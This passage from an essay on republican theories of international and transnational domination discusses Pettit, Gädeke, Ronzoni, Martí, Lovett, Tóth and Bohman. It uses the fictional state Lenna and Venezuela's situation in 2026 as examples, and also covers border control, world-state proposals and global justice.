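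Pettit asks for protection and resources sufficient for freedom, not for equal wealth. But where money buys power, having enough for freedom requires something close to equal wealth. A country that can't pay for lawyers, trade negotiators or a few months' reserve of grain will find it hard to speak frankly to anyone. Buckinx and colleagues acknowledge that people often need resources to withstand domination. The redistribution Pettit's ideal requires thus depends partly on empirical facts, and it might cost rich states much more than Rawls's duty of assistance would.

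### Would powerful states want this?

Pettit says that a political ideal is only a wish-list unless it is addressed to agents who could act on it, and he addresses his mainly to states. He also holds that it is in their interests. This is plainly true of weak states, which have a lot to lose from domination and little prospect of dominating anybody.

Powerful states are harder to persuade. Pettit grants that using their superior power may clearly serve their interests. But he argues that most states, including oppressive ones, claim to speak for their own people and to want a world of equally free peoples. Even if these claims are hypocritical, others can hold them to what they say. If they show indifference to the ideal, other states will think less of them, and they will lose soft power, the ability to influence others without threats or payments.

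Losing esteem does harm a state, but the loss may be smallest where domination is worst, because states that fear a great power will be slow to show their disapproval. A great power can also often withstand the loss. In 1986, ninety-four states voted against the United States over Nicaragua, and it didn't comply.

A better argument to offer a powerful state may be that it could one day be weak. A government that expects a rival to overtake it in thirty years has reason to accept rules now that will protect its country later. Its position is roughly that of Rawls's representatives, except that its uncertainty is real. But the argument weakens as a state grows more confident of keeping its lead, so it is least likely to convince the states that most need persuading.

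### Domination without a culprit

The political theorist Mark Rigstad objects that Pettit's theory misses much of what is wrong with the world order. On his reading, Pettit recognises domination only where identifiable agents impose it, intentionally or through negligence, and so offers too little against domination that arises from global structures. Buckinx and colleagues also hold that domination need not come from any single agent. The overlapping effects of many agents acting without coordination, and perhaps without meaning any harm, can still oppress people across borders. Amy Allen takes up this point in their volume, in a chapter criticising Pettit's model.

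Suppose forty coffee-exporting countries each plant more to pay their debts. The price falls by half, and all forty have to cut their school budgets. The forty parliaments have lost options, as Lenna's parliament did, but this case has no counterpart to Dorvany, because no single trader, bank or government could have prevented the loss by acting differently.

Pettit could draw a reply from one of his footnotes, where he holds that only agents, whether individuals or corporate bodies, can dominate anyone. But some structures make it easier for agents to dominate, and he is willing to call life under them "structural domination". Freeing people from domination by agents will often require changing those structures first.

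This covers the coffee exporters if low prices put them at the mercy of a lender or a large buyer, which could well happen. It doesn't cover the lost school budgets by themselves. Pettit could say that these are a misfortune, or even an injustice, but not a loss of freedom in his sense. Comparing them to a natural misfortune is slightly misleading, because people made the coffee market and governments acting together could change its rules. His goal of a non-dominating commercial order gives governments some reason to do so. He still has to accept that a world without domination could be very unfair, but that seems tolerable in a definition of freedom based on what some agents could do to others.

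Rigstad also argues that Pettit overvalues the self-sufficiency of states and exaggerates how separate peoples are. The first criticism fits the 2016 essay poorly, since Pettit argues there that a people can be free only if a common international order restrains the bodies around it. The second is more troublesome because Pettit defines a people as those who live under one state. This makes it awkward to describe a group that shares a source of domination but not a government, such as the workers of one company in ten countries.

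### How weak are international agencies?

International lawyers have doubts about Pettit's picture of agencies as accountable but weak. Thomas (2015), in *"Globalising sovereignty"?*, tests his assumptions against the practice of international law and institutions, using examples largely from international economic law, where agencies can be quite powerful. When a dispute panel of the World Trade Organization rules against a member, rules agreed in the 1990s make the decision binding, subject to appeal, unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate with tariffs. Members consented to this system when they joined, but they could not foresee how panels would interpret it, and a small trading country would find it very hard to leave.

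Pettit can accept most of this. *Legitimate International Institutions* starts from the danger that agencies will dominate states, and his constraint about common standards is meant to prevent this. He can consistently call agencies both weak and dangerous, because the same agency can be weak against one member and strong against another. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases. Appointments need every WTO member's consent, so Jamaica could formally have done the same, but a small country that tried it would have risked retaliation from larger members.

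The objection is stronger against the claim that agencies are accountable to states. An agency may answer to its strongest members and dominate the others, in which case control by "the states" does not protect a state that has little share in it. Common standards will protect such a state only if it also has a real say in how the agency interprets them.

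## Do undemocratic states have a claim not to be dominated?

Pettit's law of peoples gives a claim against outside domination only to representative states, which are controlled by their own people. Oppressive states and states too weak to provide basic services have no such claim of their own. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit nevertheless holds that every people has a claim against domination by outsiders, whatever kind of state it lives under. The people of a dictatorship therefore have an interest in one day controlling a state that no outsider dominates. But he thinks it would be "madness" to hold up the independence of the dictatorship itself as an ideal, since that could amount to a licence for mass murder.

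Some undemocratic states can be representative in Pettit's sense. He distinguishes responsive representation, in which officials have to follow what the people want, from indicative representation, in which the officials' views are a good sign of the people's. A monarchy that governs competently and oppresses nobody might represent its people indicatively, and Pettit would accept that as representation. This concession is surprising because he also thinks that a benevolent despot's subjects are unfree. It narrows the dispute to states that oppress or fail their people, but somebody still has to decide which states those are.

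### Two reasons for leaving these states out

In *The Domination of States*, the political theorist Dorothea Gädeke finds two reasons in Pettit's work for the restriction. One is that citizens form a collective people only if they control their state. Under a dictator, they are just many individuals living in the same territory. A foreign power that dominates the state then dominates the dictator and his ministers, but not a collective people, because none exists. Pettit partly contradicts this in his 2016 essay, where he says that every state has a people in whose name it claims to act. But he calls the people an agent only if it controls the state.

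The other reason is that dominating the state may do enough good to outweigh what is bad about it, even if there is a people under the dictator. If a foreign government can make a regime close its torture centres, the regime's opponents have less to fear. Pettit writes that outsiders may "applaud" some uses of dominating control over illegitimate states. Laborde and Ronzoni take a similar view of failed states and oppressive regimes.

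These reasons require different things of the foreign power. If there is no people to dominate, the power owes no justification for its hold over the state, though it can still wrong individuals. If there is one, the power has to show that its hold does enough good. Gädeke rejects both reasons.

### What an outsider takes from a people under a dictator

Her argument begins with what it means to dominate a group, and uses a theory of group agency that Pettit developed with the philosopher Christian List. Imagine that three of Lenna's ministers have to decide whether to build a gas terminal. They agree to build it only if Lenna can afford it and there is a real danger that Dorvany will cut off the gas. The prime minister believes both. The finance minister fears Dorvany but thinks Lenna can't pay. The energy minister thinks Lenna can pay but that the danger is imaginary. If they vote on each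 question, they will find by two to one that Lenna can afford the terminal, that the danger is real, and that they should not build it.

The ministers need a way to notice this contradiction and decide which vote to give up. If they keep their votes on cost and danger, the government will build a terminal that two of the three ministers opposed. A group's judgments depend on its members, but nobody can work them out just by counting the members' views on each issue.

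Gädeke infers that dominating a group means dominating its members in what they decide and do together. This doesn't require a group mind, and it differs from dominating each member in private life. Every violinist in an orchestra could be free at home while a patron had the power to stop the orchestra from playing Mahler's Fifth. Similarly, citizens with secure private lives could drop a plan for free health care because they expected a foreign power to object.

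But a dictator's subjects may not decide anything together. Gädeke points out that in Pettit's theory, a group's members can be mostly passive so long as they could protest or leave. She considers the objection that people can't easily leave a state, so subjects of a dictatorship may lack even this minimal control. Her argument doesn't depend on their having it, because even subjects with no say in what the state does can, in principle, take it over and remake it.

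In 1789 the French writer Emmanuel Sieyès distinguished the nation's power to make a constitution, which political theorists call constituent power, from the powers that a constitution gives to parliaments and officials. On this view, the people keep the power to make a new constitution even when a dictator seizes the powers of office. Pettit describes a people without a representative state as a potential agent with a residual power of this kind.

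Gädeke describes a small country, A, with a brutal dictator and a much stronger neighbour, B. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a state that dominates nobody. They can't change the balance of power with B, so they can carry out their plans only as long as B approves or doesn't care. Because of B's power, the people of A could never have fully taken over their state, before or after the revolution. A foreign lender that can demand new institutions in return for a loan has similar power, because citizens may protest against the lender but have no common institutions through which to control it.

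The example shows why outside domination can matter to people who have no say in their government. But it doesn't quite support Gädeke's conclusion that dominating a state always means dominating its people, because B's power in the example covers almost everything A might do. If B controlled only A's supply of fighter jets, it could dominate the dictator's choices about his air force and still leave the people free to write whatever constitution they liked. Her argument is strongest when an outside power has broad control over a country, which is also the kind of power republicans have most reason to fear.

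### Can the gains make up for it?

Gädeke gives three arguments against justifying domination by the good it does. The first is that the good is hard to measure. A government that jails its critics may still protect its citizens' savings and contracts against powerful foreigners, so weakening it could leave its citizens exposed. Outsiders may also support the people who oppress the population. Critics of democracy promotion, for instance, argue that imposed elections have often strengthened established elites.

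She also asks who decides that the gains are large enough. If the dominating state decides alone, it is already exercising the power it needs to justify, and no one else controls that power even if the state has a good reason to use it.

Her deepest argument is that interference is an event, whereas domination is a continuing relation. If Lenna were a dictatorship, Dorvany might promise to use its hold over the gas supply only to get political prisoners released. Even if it succeeded, it could use the same hold next month to close a radio station, and nobody in Lenna could stop it. An outsider may be able to justify a particular act of interference, but it can't have a standing power to interfere in that way without also being able to interfere in others.

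These arguments show that domination is still domination when its results are good, but not that it can never be the lesser evil. The dictator's power over his subjects is a continuing relation too, and his subjects might reasonably prefer a weakened dictator with a foreign master to an independent one who is killing them. Pettit's supporters can make this comparison while accepting everything Gädeke says about the nature of domination, but they can't let the foreign master make it for everyone else.

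### What outsiders could still do to an oppressor

Gädeke wants every state, including oppressive ones, to be a full member of the international order. Her order rules out dominating interference, but oppressive states could still face interference under institutions that they share in and that can hold the interveners to account. For example, a regional organisation could impose sanctions under rules that bind all its members. States may also have to give up exclusive authority over some domestic matters, since she thinks of sovereignty as equal standing in shared institutions.

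Dictators would then help to run those institutions, and they might use their votes to protect one another. Gädeke is aware that international bodies mainly bring governments together. She wants individuals and groups to have ways to challenge what these bodies do, and she wants the bodies to include panels of citizens who could identify new complaints of domination. Peoples would also have a claim to foreign help in building free institutions, with the funds secured in advance so that the help didn't depend on a donor's goodwill.

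Gädeke acknowledges that in practice this may look much like Pettit's order. He already requires states to give relief multilaterally and under recognised standards, and he has suggested treating some less than representative states as if they were legitimate, so that their citizens can appeal to the promises those states make abroad. But he recommends this because it is useful, and others could withdraw the status when it stopped being useful. Gädeke regards this power to suspend a state's claim not to be dominated as itself domination.

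Gädeke's proposal gives little guidance for emergencies in which no suitable institution exists. In 1979 Tanzania's army, after repelling an invasion by Uganda, drove out Idi Amin, whose regime had killed vast numbers of Ugandans. The Organisation of African Unity had not authorised this. It would be hard to tell Amin's victims that the Tanzanians should have waited at the border until Africa had better institutions. Her distinction is more useful for judging the aftermath, when Tanzanian troops stayed on and their government had considerable influence over who ruled Uganda.

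### Venezuela after January 2026

Nicolás Maduro became president of Venezuela in 2013. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared that he had won another term but didn't publish detailed results. Tallies the opposition collected from polling stations showed a clear victory for its candidate, Edmundo González. Maduro stayed in power until 3 January 2026, when US forces captured him and his wife, Cilia Flores, to face narco-terrorism and other charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, so his party continued to govern.

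Seelke, in *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy*, describes what followed. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, set out a plan for stabilisation, then economic recovery and political reconciliation, and finally a political transition. Two huge earthquakes in June slowed stabilisation. The US government has concentrated on securing economic deals and a military agreement with the acting government. It has also supported talks between the acting government and the opposition, which have made progress towards choosing a new supreme court and electoral council. In October Rubio said that the United States had "significant influence" over the direction and results of the talks, and that it could use sanctions to make the acting government keep its commitments.

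By late November nobody had set a date for elections in Venezuela. A month earlier, Rodríguez had promised elections, guarantees for protests and a review of court cases, but Montero notes in *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha* that she gave no timetable. *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Rubio said elections would "ideally" take place in 2027, but gave no guarantee and named four reforms that had to come first. On 25 November, *US Wants Credible Vote From Venezuela Talks* (Mann, 2026) reported that the State Department had welcomed a fourth round of talks and called for credible elections.

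The opposition leader María Corina Machado returned from exile on 25 October and is pressing for a vote in 2027. Rodríguez has left open whether she would stand. According to *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (Mann, 2026), she told *The New Yorker* that she had never wished to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked if she would run.

On Pettit's view, Maduro's state had no claim of its own against domination, so its loss of independence is not in itself wrong. But he would still have several reasons to condemn the American intervention. The United States acted alone, which leaves Venezuelans dependent on one government's goodwill. It seized Maduro on charges under American law, not under a standard that states had jointly agreed to enforce. Pettit also holds that outsiders should aim to restore a state to proper working order, whereas Rubio's plan leaves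 the political transition until last. Pettit's principles would, however, allow joint pressure for a fair electoral council or an end to political arrests. His earlier remark about applauding control over illegitimate states suggests that he could also welcome some of what American pressure achieves.

On Gädeke's argument, the capture was also wrong, and so is the power the United States has held since. In her example, B only had to wait and see what A's revolutionaries did. The United States removed the president itself and now has influence over the choice of the court and the electoral council, which will decide how Venezuelans can change their government. Venezuelans aren't powerless. Seelke observes that Machado's return has put pressure on American officials as well as on Rodríguez. But Venezuelans can't vote Rubio out. Even a fair election wouldn't be enough for Gädeke if the winner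 could govern only as long as Washington approved.

None of this would entitle Maduro to return to office, because the claim belongs to the people, not to whoever rules them. Gädeke's view would allow other states to support the same talks through an organisation in which Venezuelans had a real voice, and to impose sanctions under shared rules about when to lift them.

A defender of the American action could reply that Venezuelans had already tried to change their government in 2024 and that Maduro had stopped them. If he had left them no usable constituent power, the United States can't have taken any away, and by removing him it may have given some back. This serious reply would be stronger if Venezuela held a free election in 2027. But eleven months after the capture, Maduro's party still held office, now governing with Washington's wishes in mind, and most of the gains that were supposed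 to justify the arrangement had been promised but not delivered.

Pettit's restriction also raises a problem of timing in Venezuela's case. The Venezuelan state will gain its own claim against domination when it becomes representative, which requires credible elections. The United States has influence over the reforms it wants before those elections, so it helps decide when they happen and therefore when Venezuela acquires a claim against it. Until then, the acting government can sign energy and military agreements that an elected government will inherit. The elected government might be free to renegotiate them, but it would be negotiating with a country that had recently captured a Venezuelan president.

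### What a democratic hegemon would have to answer for

If Pettit is right, a democratic hegemon has less to answer for in dominating an autocracy than in dominating another democracy. It must still answer for acting alone, for ignoring recognised standards and for any harm to individuals. But on his view its power over the autocracy does not in itself wrong that state, and the hegemon will usually decide which states are autocratic enough to be treated this way. Republics with empires have a poor record in such judgments. Harrington expected his commonwealth to spread liberty to its provinces, but Machiavelli thought that republics made the harshest masters.

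Pettit could drop the restriction without defending tyrants. In 2010 he called the domination of a group an evil as far as it goes, and he already grants every people a claim of its own. He could add that broad power over any state violates its people's claim, and that outsiders may override this claim only to prevent something worse. The hegemon would then have to justify its power for as long as it kept it, even over a country with an unelected government.

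## Whose freedom counts, that of states or of individuals?

Pettit and Gädeke disagree about which states have a claim against domination, but both base the claim on what domination does to people. Other republicans agree. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Miriam Ronzoni (2024) holds that everyone has a right not to be dominated by anyone else, wherever they live. A seamstress has this right against the foreign company that buys the shirts she sews as well as against her own country's police. Many liberals instead think that duties of justice arise only between people who share a state or some scheme of cooperation.

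Republicans disagree about which institutions can secure this right. Republican internationalists, including Pettit, Ronzoni and Cécile Laborde, want a world of free states, with enough international regulation to keep them free. Republican cosmopolitans want democratic institutions above or across states that are directly accountable to individuals. José Luis Martí, a legal theorist in Barcelona, wants a world republic.

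### Giving power back to states

Laborde and Ronzoni start from globalisation's effect on governments. A clothing company can press a poor country's government to keep labour standards low, or to overlook breaches, because it could buy its shirts elsewhere. The same mobility gives it power over richer countries, which may weaken their own labour protections to keep jobs at home. Intimidation, in Pettit's sense, may be enough without any threat. Workers in both countries end up at their employers' mercy, largely because their governments can no longer protect them.

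Ronzoni describes such countries as hollowed out. They hold regular elections, but their governments are under pressure to look responsible to investors, even when that means failing the voters. Citizens may have equal control over the state while the state's own power shrinks.

One remedy would be to move power up to the level at which the companies operate. Internationalists resist this because they think people can control only a government of limited size. Citizens have to be close enough to decisions to influence them, understand who makes them, and stay watchful for years. Ronzoni doubts that they could do this under a distant world government or many overlapping agencies. In a passage quoted in Lovett's *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* (2016), she and Laborde argue that only states combine the rule of law, democratic control and equal standing among citizens in a single structure.

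Giving power back to states would take much international regulation. Ronzoni draws on the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that countries can't have democracy, national independence and fully global markets at once. He would limit the markets. The Bretton Woods agreements of 1944 let governments control the movement of capital across their borders while they rebuilt trade, and Rodrik wants a modern equivalent. Laborde and Ronzoni's proposals include a global tax on financial transactions, a more democratic World Trade Organization, and a dividend for the poor from the world's natural resources.

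Such rules have to meet three conflicting requirements, a problem Ronzoni had already explored in a 2017 article on global institutions. They must be strong enough to protect states, leave states their normal sovereign powers, and be simple enough for citizens to follow. To enforce a minimum tax on companies, for example, an international body would have to define profit, inspect national tax offices and penalise states that cheat, all of which would take power away from national parliaments. If states kept a veto over the body, low-tax countries could block enforcement. If states split the work among several agencies so that none became too strong, hardly any voter would know whom to blame. Ronzoni calls the task a delicate balancing act and doesn't claim to have a formula for it.

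### Solidarity between peoples

Her plan also has a problem of motivation, because it asks people to keep their main loyalty to their own country while they work for a demanding international programme. Ronzoni thinks they could do both out of solidarity, a word she traces to Roman law, under which people bound *in solidum* were each liable for the debts of all. She thinks peoples need the kind of solidarity that workers have on strike. The workers share a fate, and each of them has a selfish reason to stand by the others, whereas someone who sends money after an earthquake feels for the victims without sharing their fate.

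Her historical model is the European republicans of the nineteenth century. They formed networks in exile and tried similar strategies in different countries, because their monarchs all depended on the same system for support. Most of the republicans wanted separate republics and had different plans for each. She suggests that parties in several countries could now campaign together for capital controls or a minimum tax, and that unions could coordinate strikes along a supply chain. Right-wing populists in different countries already coordinate their campaigns against globalisation.

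She also cites a 2017 survey that asked EU citizens to choose a metaphor for the Union. The options were a common home, an apartment building, a courtyard and a sinking ship. The apartment building won by a decent margin. Residents of such a building have their own homes but have to look after the structure together.

The survey is weak evidence for the rest of the world, because Europeans already share institutions and respondents gave up nothing by choosing a metaphor. The history is mixed too. In 1848 and 1849, Hungarian revolutionaries fought Croats and Romanians as well as the Habsburg emperor. Countries today may also gain from their neighbours' weakness. A state that attracts companies with low taxes gains while the states they leave lose, at least until another state undercuts it. Ronzoni recognises that tax competition breeds distrust. Her kind of solidarity seems most likely among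 countries losing to the same outsider, such as Lenna and the six small neighbours that could join it against Dorvany.

### A republic of the world

Martí makes a similar diagnosis but draws a very different conclusion. In an essay in Diacrítica's *Neo-republicanismo* (2010), he argues that preventing global domination requires a global public authority. Republicans already reason this way about domestic politics. They want a state that can make employers obey the law, rather than relying on employers to protect workers by signing agreements with one another.

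Martí's republic would have a constitution, separate branches of government, and representatives who answer to individuals as well as to states. It could override states on some matters, but they would remain sovereign over many others. Because so much power would be dangerous, its constitution would restrict it more tightly than national constitutions restrict national governments. It would also need new methods of representation and popular control.

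Martí presents this as a supplement to Pettit's law of peoples. Pettit rejects a world state mainly because he thinks distrust between cultures makes it infeasible. Martí asks whether a world republic would be desirable if it were possible. He thinks the answer already matters, because if a world run by states became an obstacle to non-domination, people would have a reason to work against it.

Other republicans propose different forms of democracy beyond the state. Núñez Donald (2023), in *Republicanismos deliberativos y democracia más allá del Estado*, compares Martí's proposal with those of Samantha Besson and James Bohman, who want many peoples to govern across borders without merging into a single people.

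In practice, Martí's republic and Ronzoni's international rules might look similar. Both would need, for example, an agency to police a minimum tax, and both would leave schools and hospitals to states. They differ over who has final authority when a state and the agency disagree. Under Ronzoni's arrangement, states would govern their common affairs together but remain separate peoples, which is called demoicracy in debates about the European Union. Under Martí's, a world constitution would settle the dispute, and the state would have to comply.

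### How much do people owe to foreigners?

Lovett, an American political theorist, defends a cosmopolitanism that doesn't require a world republic. He thinks there is no feasible alternative to states for now. His question is whether people owe foreigners as much economic justice as they owe their fellow citizens, which covers working conditions and opportunities as well as income. Most republicans who have written about this say no, and Lovett reconstructs their argument in seven steps:

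1. People need a state to protect them from domination.
2. The state must answer to them, or it will dominate them itself.
3. Extreme poverty can leave a state unable to protect its people.
4. Well-ordered states can't do the job for it without ruling people who have no control over them, so they owe it help until it can do the job itself.
5. Large inequalities among citizens undermine their control of their own state.
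6. Citizens therefore owe one another a substantial degree of equality.
7. This duty is more demanding than the duty to help poor states, so people owe their compatriots more.

The fifth step doesn't apply between countries. If Norwegians are much richer than Malawians, this doesn't in itself stop either people from controlling its own government.

Lovett objects that poverty also causes domination directly. A woman who needs treatment for HIV and can't pay for it may accept a job under an abusive boss, whether or not her country is a democracy. Inequality can have the same effect, because people who see others prospering may come to regard more things as necessities and accept worse terms to get them. Lovett thinks the woman's consent is a reason not to forbid her from taking the job, but not a reason against giving her better options.

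The two views imply different priorities for aid. On the view Lovett criticises, aid should go first to countries where poverty prevents democracy. India had a reasonably well-functioning democracy when he wrote, but about 300 million people there lived on less than $1.25 a day. On Lovett's view, they have a strong claim to aid because they are so vulnerable to employers. His view also gives republicans a reason to favour more open borders, since an employer has less power over workers who can move abroad.

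In an earlier essay, in the same issue of Diacrítica as Martí's, Lovett argues that each society should pay its members the highest basic income it can sustain, and that rich societies should also increase foreign aid until the last unit of money reduces domination as much abroad as it would at home. Suppose that another million euros of basic income would let 20 people at home leave abusive employers, and that a million in aid would let 400 people do so abroad. Additional money should then go to aid until the two numbers are equal. This could require enormous transfers, because the same amount of money usually achieves more in poor countries.

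Lovett's point about poverty is hard to deny, but he is less convincing when he says that enough equality to protect individuals from exploitation would surely be enough for democracy too. A generous basic income lets people refuse bad jobs, but it doesn't stop a billionaire from buying newspapers and funding candidates. If democracy also requires limits on wealth at the top, citizens still owe one another something they don't owe foreigners. Lovett doubts that democracy requires so much equality, and he notes that republicans tend to support the claim that it does with a line from Rousseau instead of evidence.

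Even if he is right about everything, internationalists can still support the same institutions, because they could accept equal duties to everyone and still think that strong states are the best means of fulfilling them.

### Does size defeat control?

Laborde (2010), in *Republicanism and Global Justice*, calls the idea of a cosmopolis, or world city, "oxymoronic" because republicans have traditionally realised their values in a particular political community. The usual objection to a world republic is its size. Miglino (2023), in *L’idea di stato globale nella filosofia politica democratico-repubblicana*, disputes the view that a global state would be too big to be democratic, which he attributes to Laborde, Ronzoni and Nadia Urbinati.

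Population size can't settle the matter. Lenna has three million inhabitants, India has more than 1.4 billion, and the world has a little over eight billion. India has more than 450 times as many people as Lenna, while the world has less than six times as many as India. If Indians can control their state, it would be odd if the much smaller step from India to the world made control impossible. An internationalist could say that India is already too big, but then about a sixth of humanity would need new, smaller states, which conflicts with the aim of keeping existing states free.

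The better argument against a world republic concerns trust and shared institutions. India has national parties, national courts and decades of experience with elections, and the world as a whole has none of these. This is a strong reason not to found a world republic soon, but it would weaken if people built such institutions.

Miglino also disputes an objection he finds in Iseult Honohan's work, that a world people could have no identity because there would be no outsiders to define it against. If a people is simply whoever lives under one state, as Pettit holds, a world republic would have a people from the start.

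Republicans have traditionally thought it important that citizens feel like one people. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, argues that both sides have concentrated on non-domination and neglected the old republican belief that free institutions last only if citizens are virtuous and patriotic. This belief favours existing states because they have a record of cultivating virtue, which untried global institutions lack. It also favours whichever community already has people's loyalty, which used to be the city and is now the state. Tóth concludes that republicans can't coherently support stronger global integration until loyalty to humanity at least begins to outweigh loyalty to states.

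Tóth calls this a bias towards the status quo, and history supports the description. A Florentine in 1500 could have used the same reasoning to reject any republic larger than Florence. People later became loyal to much larger states, often after those states had taught them in school and drafted them into armies. If loyalty can develop after institutions are created, its absence today doesn't show that a world republic could never gain it. But founding one would be a considerable risk, since it would be most fragile while few people cared about it.

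The greater control that citizens have over a small state may also be worth less than it seems. A citizen of Lenna has a three-millionth share in a parliament that doesn't dare to license a radio station. In a world republic, her share would be thousands of times smaller, but her government could make Dorvany keep supplying gas. Internationalists hope that good rules would spare her from having to choose between a larger share and a more powerful government.

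### Could anyone escape or resist it?

Besides doubting that a world federation is feasible, Pettit objects that its members would have no right to leave. According to Martí's essay in Diacrítica, this worries him more than the concentration of power. Miglino finds a similar argument in Rainer Bauböck, who says that a global state could not be democratic because nobody could leave the community.

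Cosmopolitans can answer that most people can't leave their own state in practice, because no other state has to admit them. Pettit doesn't think this makes them unfree, as long as they share control of the government. By the same standard, a world republic that its citizens controlled wouldn't dominate them just because they had nowhere else to go.

The objection is much stronger if control fails. After Venezuela's 2024 election, the opposition candidate, Edmundo González, took refuge in Spain. If a world republic became a tyranny, its opponents would have no refuge and no foreign government to help them. A world of separate states contains many tyrannies, but it's unlikely that every state would become one at once.

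Martí's states could provide some insurance, since they would keep governments of their own. But if they were strong enough to resist a tyrannical world government, the largest of them would also be strong enough to defy a lawful one. To enforce the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling for Nicaragua, a world republic would have had to be more powerful than the United States, at least in that dispute, and smaller states could hardly have resisted it. A tight constitution would reduce the danger, but somebody has to enforce a constitution too. (Some writers also recommend a world state as a cure for anarchy.)

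### Who speaks for outsiders?

Internationalists rely on states to protect people, but a state answers to its own citizens. Lovett gives the example of farm subsidies in rich countries, which increase the supply of cheap crops on the world market and hold back development in poor countries. Legislators who vote for the subsidies may be doing what their voters want. The foreign farmers who lose income have no vote, and better democratic control in the rich country might even leave them worse off.

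According to *Free states for free citizens!?*, internationalists think that international institutions are necessary to prevent domination among states, but that states should control these institutions. The farmers would therefore have to rely on their own government to argue for them in a body such as the World Trade Organization. If each state has one vote, Lenna has as much say as India, so one Lennan counts for as much as 450 Indians. If votes go by population, Lenna has less than 0.04 per cent of the votes, and its people could lose every time. An internationalist can defend equal votes for states as protection for a permanent minority, but a cosmopolitan can ask why an Indian should count for so much less than a Lennan when both sides accept that everyone has the same right not to be dominated. Federations often compromise by having one chamber for states and another for individuals.

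Giving votes only to states is hardest to defend when a government is the main danger to its own people. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, Maduro's envoys continued to speak for the country at the United Nations, including for the Venezuelans who had voted against him. A world parliament might have given those voters their own representatives, but only if someone other than Maduro's officials had counted the votes in the parliamentary election.

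## Can people hold power to account across borders?

A nurse from a poorer country works in a hospital in Lenna, on a visa that lapses if she loses her job. Her manager likes her and has never mentioned the visa. Still, she doesn't ask to be paid for her overtime, because he could end her right to stay by dismissing her. Lenna's parliament wrote the visa rule, and she has no vote there. Her own government could complain, but its economy relies on the money that nurses abroad send home, so it keeps quiet.

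Her situation is an example of transnational domination, in which the victims are individuals or groups. Buckinx and colleagues distinguish it from international domination, in which the victim is a state or a people. Lenna might treat the nurse's country as an equal and still subject her to rules she has no standing to challenge.

### Migrants at the border and inside it

In *Republicanism and the legitimacy of state border controls* (2023), Tóth describes how border controls expose migrants to other people's power. This can begin far from the border, because rich states get their neighbours to stop migrants on the way, as the EU did in its 2016 deal with Turkey. Migrants have no control over such agreements. Those who apply to enter legally depend on officials. Supervisors, campaign groups and political parties may monitor these officials, but the applicants have no say. After admission,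 migrants may face deportation, usually lack full political rights, and often need to keep a job to keep a visa. Those who entered illegally are in the worst position. An employer, landlord or neighbour can report them, and they can't safely go to the police about any of these people.

Pettit denies that border controls in themselves dominate anyone. Among the republicans who disagree, Costa wants open borders, but most object only to states setting the rules unilaterally. Iseult Honohan would give migrants a say in decisions about their own entry and in making immigration policy. Others want an international body to supervise states.

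Sager (2023) argues in *Ciudadanía republicana radical para un mundo en movimiento* that migrants can't avoid domination while political membership centres on the nation-state. He wants local, regional and transnational forms of membership that carry real political power. He says migrants already belong to the places they live in, as parents, workers, neighbours and members of churches.

In earlier work that Tóth discusses, Sager argues that nothing can replace the vote. Courts can enforce existing law equally but can't change it. Unions may see migrants as competitors for their members' jobs. Protest movements can't offer legal guarantees, and migrants' home governments have little power abroad. Tóth corrects the last point by pointing out that the United States is usually quite successful in looking after its citizens in Bulgaria, though Bulgaria can't do the same for its citizens in the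 United States.

### The republican case for border control

Tóth accepts that border controls dominate migrants, but he argues that non-domination supports keeping the controls as strongly as removing them. If an international body or the migrants decide how many people Lenna admits, Lenna's citizens lose some of their control over their own laws. A government can also dominate its citizens by persistently ignoring what a democratic majority wants on immigration, whether that is more or less of it.

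He adds that some studies find that mass immigration weakens trust, which could weaken civic virtue. It may also reduce support for parts of the welfare state, such as unemployment benefit. Tóth recognises that these worries are about the level of immigration, not who sets it. An international body could in principle choose a level that avoided the harm.

He makes two exceptions. States must admit refugees, because refugees who are turned away face something far worse than a receiving society's loss of control. And all migrants should be able to contest decisions about their own admission. Beyond that, he thinks republicans need some other moral principle to settle the matter.

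In reply to Tóth, Johan Rochel points out that Western Europe has received migrants for over sixty years without any of its countries becoming an autocracy. Tóth answers that these countries had border controls throughout, so their experience is weak evidence about open borders. Matthew Hoye draws on Machiavelli's praise of Rome for taking in newcomers, and suggests that republican values stay strong only if people sometimes challenge them. Tóth replies that restricting immigration is the safer option.

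Tóth shows republican reasons on both sides, but not that they are equally strong, because losses that are hard to compare can still differ in size. His argument also works much better for admission than for what happens afterwards. If Lenna let the nurse change employers without losing her visa, her manager would lose most of his power over her, and Lenna's citizens would still decide how many nurses to admit. Tóth himself says that the two questions are separate.

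His right to contest is rather narrow. An applicant could argue that an official had misapplied the rules, but not that the rules should be different. Honohan's proposal would allow challenges to the rules themselves. Tóth resists it because it could give political rights in one country to millions of people elsewhere.

### Being able to start the argument

In his book *Democracy across Borders* (2007), the American philosopher James Bohman developed a theory of how people could challenge the rules themselves. He understands domination differently from Pettit. In the paper *Democratizing the Transnational Polity* (2007), he follows Henry Richardson in holding that domination involves a "normative power", the power to change other people's rights and duties. Parliaments and visa officials both have this power. They dominate people when they use it on those who have no remedy and no effective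 way to influence its use. An administrator who imposes new duties impartially, under published rules and for the common good, may still dominate those who have to obey.

This definition fits the nurse's relation to Lenna's parliament well but Dorvany's pipeline badly, because a government that cuts off gas doesn't claim to change anyone's duties. Lenna would have no heating but the same legal rights as before. Bohman's definition therefore seems best taken as an account of one important kind of domination, which people suffer under rules and officials, rather than as a replacement for Pettit's.

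In Bohman's view, people escape this kind of domination only if they have what he calls the democratic minimum, the ability to start public deliberation both about particular problems and about the basic rules for making decisions. Slaves may answer their master's questions, and a mild master may even take their advice, but unlike citizens, they can't decide what the discussion is about. Bohman takes this idea from Hannah Arendt, who regarded the capacity to begin something new as the supreme human freedom.

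Consultation therefore isn't enough. Suppose Lenna's interior ministry asks foreign nurses every year what they think of its visa fees, and lowers the fees when they complain. The nurses still have no way to bring up the rule that ties them to one employer. Bohman makes the same objection to a kind of society that Rawls considered decent, in which rulers consult their subjects but also decide which reasons count.

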